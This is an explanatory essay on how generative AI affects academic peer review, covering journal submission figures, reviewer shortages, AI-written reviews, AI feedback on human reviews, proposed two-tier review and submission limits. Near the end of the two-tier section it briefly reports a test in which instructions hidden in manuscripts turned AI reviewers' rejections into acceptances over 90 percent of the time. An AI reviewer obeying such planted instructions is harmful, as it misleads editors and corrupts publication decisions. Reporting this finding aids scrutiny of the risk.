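*Business & Information Systems Engineering* (BISE), a journal about how organisations use information technology, has published unusually detailed figures. Its editors, Hanneke, Hering and colleagues (2026), report them in *Academic Publishing in the Age of Generative AI*.

| | 2010 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 96 | 302 | 602 |
| Rejected before review | 68.7% | 78.2% | 79.4% |
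| Invitations that reviewers accepted | 79.4% | 63.6% | 57.5% |
| Reviewers who took part | 122 | 288 | 270 |
| Average days from submission to a reviewer's agreement | 24 | 38 | 43 |

The number of reviewers for 2025 may still rise, because some reviews were unfinished when the editors counted. The falling acceptance rate for review invitations is better evidence that reviewers are becoming harder to recruit. Submissions were growing long before ChatGPT, and the editors also attribute the growth to a larger research community and the journal's rising popularity.

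*Organization Science* received 42 percent more submissions from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. Gartenberg and colleagues attribute nearly all of the increase to manuscripts with AI-generated writing. To cope, the journal increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and doubled its senior editors to about 60. These editors are volunteers too, and some deputy editors handle more than 250 manuscripts a year.

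Editors in other fields describe similar problems, but with less data. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026) reports that journal editors at recent conferences in applied linguistics and writing studies said their submissions had doubled or tripled in a year. Roy Perlis, who edits the medical journal *JAMA+ AI*, sees more submissions, more weak ones, and academics who are less willing to review, according to a summary in Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Keeping a Human in the Loop* (2026). In *Could AI Help Fix Peer Review, or Will it Only Make Things Worse?* (2026), the radiologist Michael Bruno writes that many invited reviewers never reply and most of the others decline. Editors then have to accept whoever is willing, with less regard for expertise.

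Conferences have grown even faster, but they can draft their authors as reviewers. When the number of papers under review nearly doubled for its 2026 conference, AAAI almost tripled its committee. The chairs admit they were worried when the number of abstracts passed 30,000, but the process worked. For 2027, AAAI expects every author to join the reviewer pool unless something serious prevents it. Journals have much less power to do this because their authors can easily submit elsewhere.

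### Manuscripts that discourage the people who read them

Anna Wexler, the bioethics editor, told Marketplace that seeing colleagues submit articles written with AI is "a little bit depressing and disheartening." This matters for peer review because reviewers volunteer partly out of respect for their colleagues.

In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, the social scientist Kevin Munger (2026) writes that reputable journals sent him three manuscripts to review in two months, and that all three seemed substantially AI-generated. The journals required authors to disclose AI use, but the disclosures were missing or incomplete. Munger complained to the editors each time, and they declined to act. Some said their publisher had ruled out formal enforcement.

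Munger judged from their style that the manuscripts were AI-written, and experienced readers often get such judgments wrong. But reviewers decide whether to help a journal based on what they believe about it, and Munger is now "much less likely" to accept requests from journals that send such papers out for review. If others react the same way, journals that screen poorly will lose their most careful reviewers first.

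### What an AI-written review adds

An editor who suspects that AI wrote a review has to compare it with the manuscript, perhaps write to the reviewer, and decide whether to keep it. This takes time even when the review turns out to be sound. If the editor sends it on unchecked, the authors have to check it themselves, and they are in a weaker position than the editor to dismiss a bad point.

At *Organization Science*, reviews with a lot of AI text weren't longer than other reviews, but they scored much worse on a standard readability formula. Gartenberg and colleagues found this even when they compared reviews of the same manuscript and allowed for differences between reviewers. The formula measures only the length of words and sentences, so it can't show whether the points were good. Still, the editors expect such reviews to take up more of editors' and authors' time. The reviews also focused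 more on theory and less on data, whereas the November reports focused on methods, so AI-written reviews don't always favor methods.

AI use in the reviews had no detectable effect on whether *Organization Science* rejected a paper. Gartenberg and colleagues think editors are probably ignoring the AI-written reviews and relying on their own judgment or on the other reviewers. That would keep the AI-written reviews from affecting the decision, but it would effectively leave the paper with one fewer reviewer than the journal intended.

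AI-assisted reviews seem to have changed some decisions at the ICLR 2024 conference. Hanneke and colleagues cite a study in which borderline papers that received such a review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Conference chairs decide on thousands of papers at once and may rely more on scores than journal editors do.

### The workload at an imaginary journal

A simple calculation shows how these costs add up. Suppose a journal receives 600 submissions a year and sends 60 percent of them to reviewers. It wants two reviews of each paper, and one invitation in four succeeds. All of these inputs are assumed. The journal then needs

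600 × 0.6 × 2 = 720 reviews, and 720 × 4 = 2,880 invitations.

If the editors discard 10 percent of the reviews as unusable, replacing those 72 reviews takes another 288 invitations. If a tenth of each round of replacements is also unusable, the journal needs 720 / 0.9 = 800 reviews in total, or 3,200 invitations. If the unusable reviews are spread randomly, about 19 percent of the papers (1 − 0.9²), or 68 of the 360, have to wait for at least one new reviewer.

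Checking takes time as well. At an assumed ten minutes each, 800 reviews would take the editors 133 hours, more than three working weeks.

| Assumptions | Reviews needed | Invitations |
|---|---|---|
| No reviews discarded, one invitation in four succeeds | 720 | 2,880 |
| 10% of reviews discarded | 800 | 3,200 |
| 10% discarded, one invitation in five succeeds | 800 | 4,000 |
| 10% discarded, one in four succeeds, but only 20% of papers sent out | 267 | 1,067 |

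The discarded reviews mean this journal has to send 320 more invitations. If lost goodwill lowered the success rate of invitations from one in four to one in five, it would have to send another 800.

The totals depend heavily on the assumptions. BISE's reviewers accepted 57.5 percent of invitations in 2025, and at that rate the 720 reviews would take only about 1,250 invitations. BISE also sends about a fifth of its submissions to reviewers, as in the table's last row. An editor can therefore save far more invitations by rejecting weak papers early than by eliminating every bad review.

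Munger recommends this, estimating that a full round of review takes an editor about 20 times as long as a desk rejection. He suggests rejecting papers for substandard prose, without having to mention AI. Such a rule could hurt people who write in a second language. At *Organization Science*, teams based entirely in countries where English is not the main language already had a desk rejection rate about 32 percentage points higher than other teams, after adjusting for readability and AI use. The editors list several possible reasons, including topic and methods, but a rule based on prose could widen the gap.

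### The case that AI already relieves reviewers

AI could also ease the shortage of reviewers. King and Worthington's comparison suggests that the best AI reviews are as good as experts' reviews. If so, a reviewer who secretly uses a strong model may send the editor a better report in less time, and some of these reviewers might otherwise have declined. On this view, a journal that catches and removes these reviews makes its own shortage worse.

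No one knows how much time reviewers save by using AI without disclosing it. Reviewers at 13 medical journals who disclosed AI use took about as long as the others, but that may reflect when they started the review more than how many hours they worked on it. Hidden use wastes the journal's effort, because an editor who gets one reviewer for every four invitations waits weeks for something the journal could have generated in minutes.

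Open use avoids most of that waste. Turner has a personal reason to want it. A paper he co-wrote on using AI in peer review had been stuck in review for more than six months because a reviewer was unavailable or unresponsive after the authors returned their revision in under a week. He describes a proposal by King and Worthington in which a journal publishes an official AI prompt. Authors run their manuscript through it, revise, and submit the final AI review with a letter explaining where they disagree with it. The editor can compare this review with a second AI review from a private prompt, and brings in human reviewers for hard cases.

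This would move much of the checking to authors, who know their papers best and can fix real errors before anyone else spends time on them. But authors could also learn to tailor their papers to the public prompt, which is presumably why the second prompt stays private.

*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), an article in *Management Science*, proposes using a trained language model as a frontline reviewer. If the model's verdict decided which papers human reviewers saw, it would need to be much more reliable than some models have been. Verma led a study in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from a 2017 language-processing conference. Four models accepted nearly all the papers and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds, while the conference had accepted fewer than a quarter. The models might have been stricter if the researchers had given them a target acceptance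 rate. Hamroun's models erred in the opposite direction, so a frontline model may be more useful for finding specific faults than for deciding which papers deserve a reviewer.

### Labelled AI reviews beside human ones

In AAAI's 2026 trial, every paper received a labelled AI review, and most survey respondents found these reviews useful. But a human reviewer who reads the AI review first may just repeat its points. AISTATS 2027, a conference on AI and statistics, guards against this by hiding the AI review from reviewers until they have written their own. Authors received all the reviews together on 16 November 2026. Reviewers and chairs can see the AI review during the discussion, but the chairs still make the decisions.

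One commenter on Bruno's article proposes the reverse order, in which reviewers start from an AI review that a person has already checked. That would save them more time, but two reviewers who start from the same text are less likely to notice what it missed.

Adding an AI review doesn't reduce the number of human reviewers a journal needs. If the imaginary journal replaced one of its two human reviews with a labelled AI review, its 3,200 invitations would fall to 1,600, but the editor would have only one human opinion on each paper. As a compromise, the journal could start with one human reviewer and invite a second only if the first disagrees with the AI about something important, though this would miss any error they share.

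### AI feedback on human reviews

Another approach is for people to write the reviews and AI to comment on them. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 40,000 reviews at the ICLR 2025 conference.

Before reviewing began, the researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half, or all of the reviews would receive feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review selected for feedback, the system checked it for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5 independently drafted comments. Further copies merged the drafts, removed inaccurate or nitpicking comments, and formatted the rest. The reviewer received the comments only if they passed automated checks. Reviewers could ignore the comments, which authors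 never saw.

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6 percent revised their review, compared with 9.4 percent in the control group. Some reviews selected for feedback received none, mostly because they didn't need any. Even if none of those were revised, about 22 percent of all the selected reviews were.

| Average or share | Control group | Selected for feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Words added to the review | 7 | 21 |
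| Length of the authors' rebuttal | 807 words | 855 words |
| Length of the reviewer's reply | 110 words | 116 words |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

Because the assignment was random, the feedback almost certainly caused the longer reviews and rebuttals. The difference in acceptance was not statistically significant. Two AI researchers also compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 percent of the time. But every reviewer in this sample had adopted most of the suggestions, so the result may not apply to the typical reviewer.

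Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer rebuttals as a sign of engagement, but the extra length could also mean more work for authors. In one of the study's examples, a reviewer asked how a method performed with the language model Llama. The feedback pointed to a table in the paper that already gave results for Llama 2, and the reviewer then requested a new experiment using Llama 3 and a particular dataset.

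In another example, the reviewer pasted two of the AI's suggested questions into the review word for word. The researchers had designed the system only to improve points reviewers had already made, but the AI had come up with those questions itself. A journal that uses such a tool should expect some of the tool's text to appear in reviews and shouldn't treat that as misconduct.

In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Review*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers about a feedback tool used in a live review process. They found opportunities and tensions, and advised designers to protect reviewers' expertise and responsibility.

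The ICLR system cost about 50 cents per review, which most journals could afford. It gives reviewers slightly more to do, so it would ease the shortage only indirectly, by reducing the number of unusable reviews. If it halved the share of reviews the imaginary journal discards, to 5 percent, the journal could send about 170 fewer of its 3,200 invitations. The trial didn't test whether feedback improves AI-written reviews, and a reviewer who generated one could paste the feedback into the chatbot.

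### A two-tier system

Texas A&M University's *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review* (2026), published on 3 December, describes a more radical plan by public health researchers Jay Maddock and Meg Patterson. AI would review simpler studies, such as surveys taken at one point in time and systematic reviews of the existing research on a question. The journal would label these papers as AI-reviewed or publish them in a companion journal. People would review experiments, studies that follow participants over time, qualitative research, meta-analyses (which combine the numbers from several studies) and papers on methods.

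People would also review a random sample of the AI-reviewed papers, and the journal would use any discrepancies and later corrections to recalibrate the AI. The AI would run on a closed system that neither keeps manuscripts nor trains on them, and authors would have to consent.

If the imaginary journal sent 30 percent of its reviewed papers to AI, it would need 30 percent fewer invitations to human reviewers, apart from those for the random checks. But nobody has yet shown that the system works, and Patterson agrees that AI review needs more testing.

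The type of study is also a rough guide to how much judgment it takes to review a paper. A systematic review that leaves out an inconvenient trial can mislead doctors, and a model that reads only the manuscript may not notice the omission. In Litvak's test, every AI system failed to notice omissions.

Patterson accepts that the AI-reviewed tier would be partly second-class, and says this is deberate, to reward more rigorous work. The division would also disadvantage researchers who can't afford a long study, however careful their surveys are. Patterson agrees that authors could game the system or flood it with AI-generated papers, but argues that journals are already flooded and that two tiers would contain the problem. Separating the papers would protect human reviewers, but it wouldn't stop authors from manipulating the AI. Hanneke and colleagues cite a test in which instructions hidden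 in manuscripts turned AI rejections into acceptances more than 90 percent of the time.

### Limits and fees for authors

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limits authors to five submissions for its 2027 edition. Its committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. The conference's public list still showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as either of the previous two editions. The number might have been higher without the limit, but the limit doesn't restrict authors who each send one or two papers.

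The US National Institutes of Health now limits each lead researcher to six grant applications a year. Patterson, quoted by Texas A&M University, says this is harder for journals because there are thousands of them and publishers can't track what each one receives. BISE's editors have discussed allowing each author two active manuscripts, or two a year, perhaps adjusted for the number of co-authors. They recognise that authors could go to other journals, and suggest a shared database. They have no current plans to introduce any of this.

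Fees could also discourage mass submission, and finance journals commonly charge them. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest considering a fee that rises with the number of papers an author has under review at once, so that most authors would pay little. A flat fee would be hardest on junior researchers and those in poorer countries. BISE's editors mention waivers and refundable deposits as ways to reduce that burden.

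These measures don't change why researchers submit so much. Gartenberg and colleagues tested the role of incentives using a list of 24 business journals that the University of Texas at Dallas introduced in 2005 to rank schools. They identified 48 schools that published much more in those journals after the list appeared and matched them with 48 similar schools that did not. After ChatGPT's release, submissions to *Organization Science* rose more from the schools that had responded to the list, and the extra papers contained AI-generated writing. The editors say the measure is indirect, but it supports their argument that universities should read candidates' papers instead of counting them.

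### Giving people a reason to review

A journal could require authors to complete a review before submitting their next paper. BISE's editors have considered this, but warn that people who review only to meet a requirement may put little effort into it. Such reviewers would also have an obvious reason to use a chatbot.

Rewards may work better than requirements. The American Association for Cancer Research guarantees that its journals will send a manuscript out for review if the author is a dues-paying member who has written good reviews for them. In a comment under Bruno's article, the association says the feedback has been incredibly positive and reports no downsides so far, though this is its own assessment. Another commenter mentions journals that give doctors continuing-education credits for reviewing. Both rewards help only some people, and a journal must check the quality of the reviews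 before granting either reward.

Paying reviewers would reach more of them. At an assumed $100 per review, the imaginary journal would spend $80,000 a year on its 800 reviews. RapidPeer's paid experts wrote good reviews, but they also followed its guidelines, so payment alone may not explain the quality. A fee per review would also reward someone who generates ten with AI in an afternoon, unless an editor checks the reviews before paying.

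### Publishing and sharing reviews

Publishing the reviews beside the paper lets readers spot generic or identical reviews. Richardson found the suspected review mill at the BMC journals because the publisher had put the reviews online. Reviewers may also take more care if they know that others will read their reviews, and signing them could bring reviewers some credit. But signing also removes the anonymity that lets reviewers be frank.

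Some researchers want to go further and publish papers first, then collect reviews in public. Bruno says this works in small, fast-moving areas of physics, where many specialists read and discuss each new paper. But few papers on medRxiv and bioRxiv, the main sites for unreviewed work in medicine and biology, receive a comment. Without editors to recruit reviewers, most papers there would go unreviewed.

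Journals could also reuse the reviews of a paper that another journal has rejected. A service called Review Commons lets authors take their reviews from journal to journal, which Hanneke and colleagues say saves reviewers' work and speeds up decisions. If the imaginary journal could reuse both reviews for a quarter of the papers it sends out, it would need a quarter fewer invitations. The next editor would need to know how the first journal had checked the reviews, since journals could otherwise keep reusing a worthless AI-written report.
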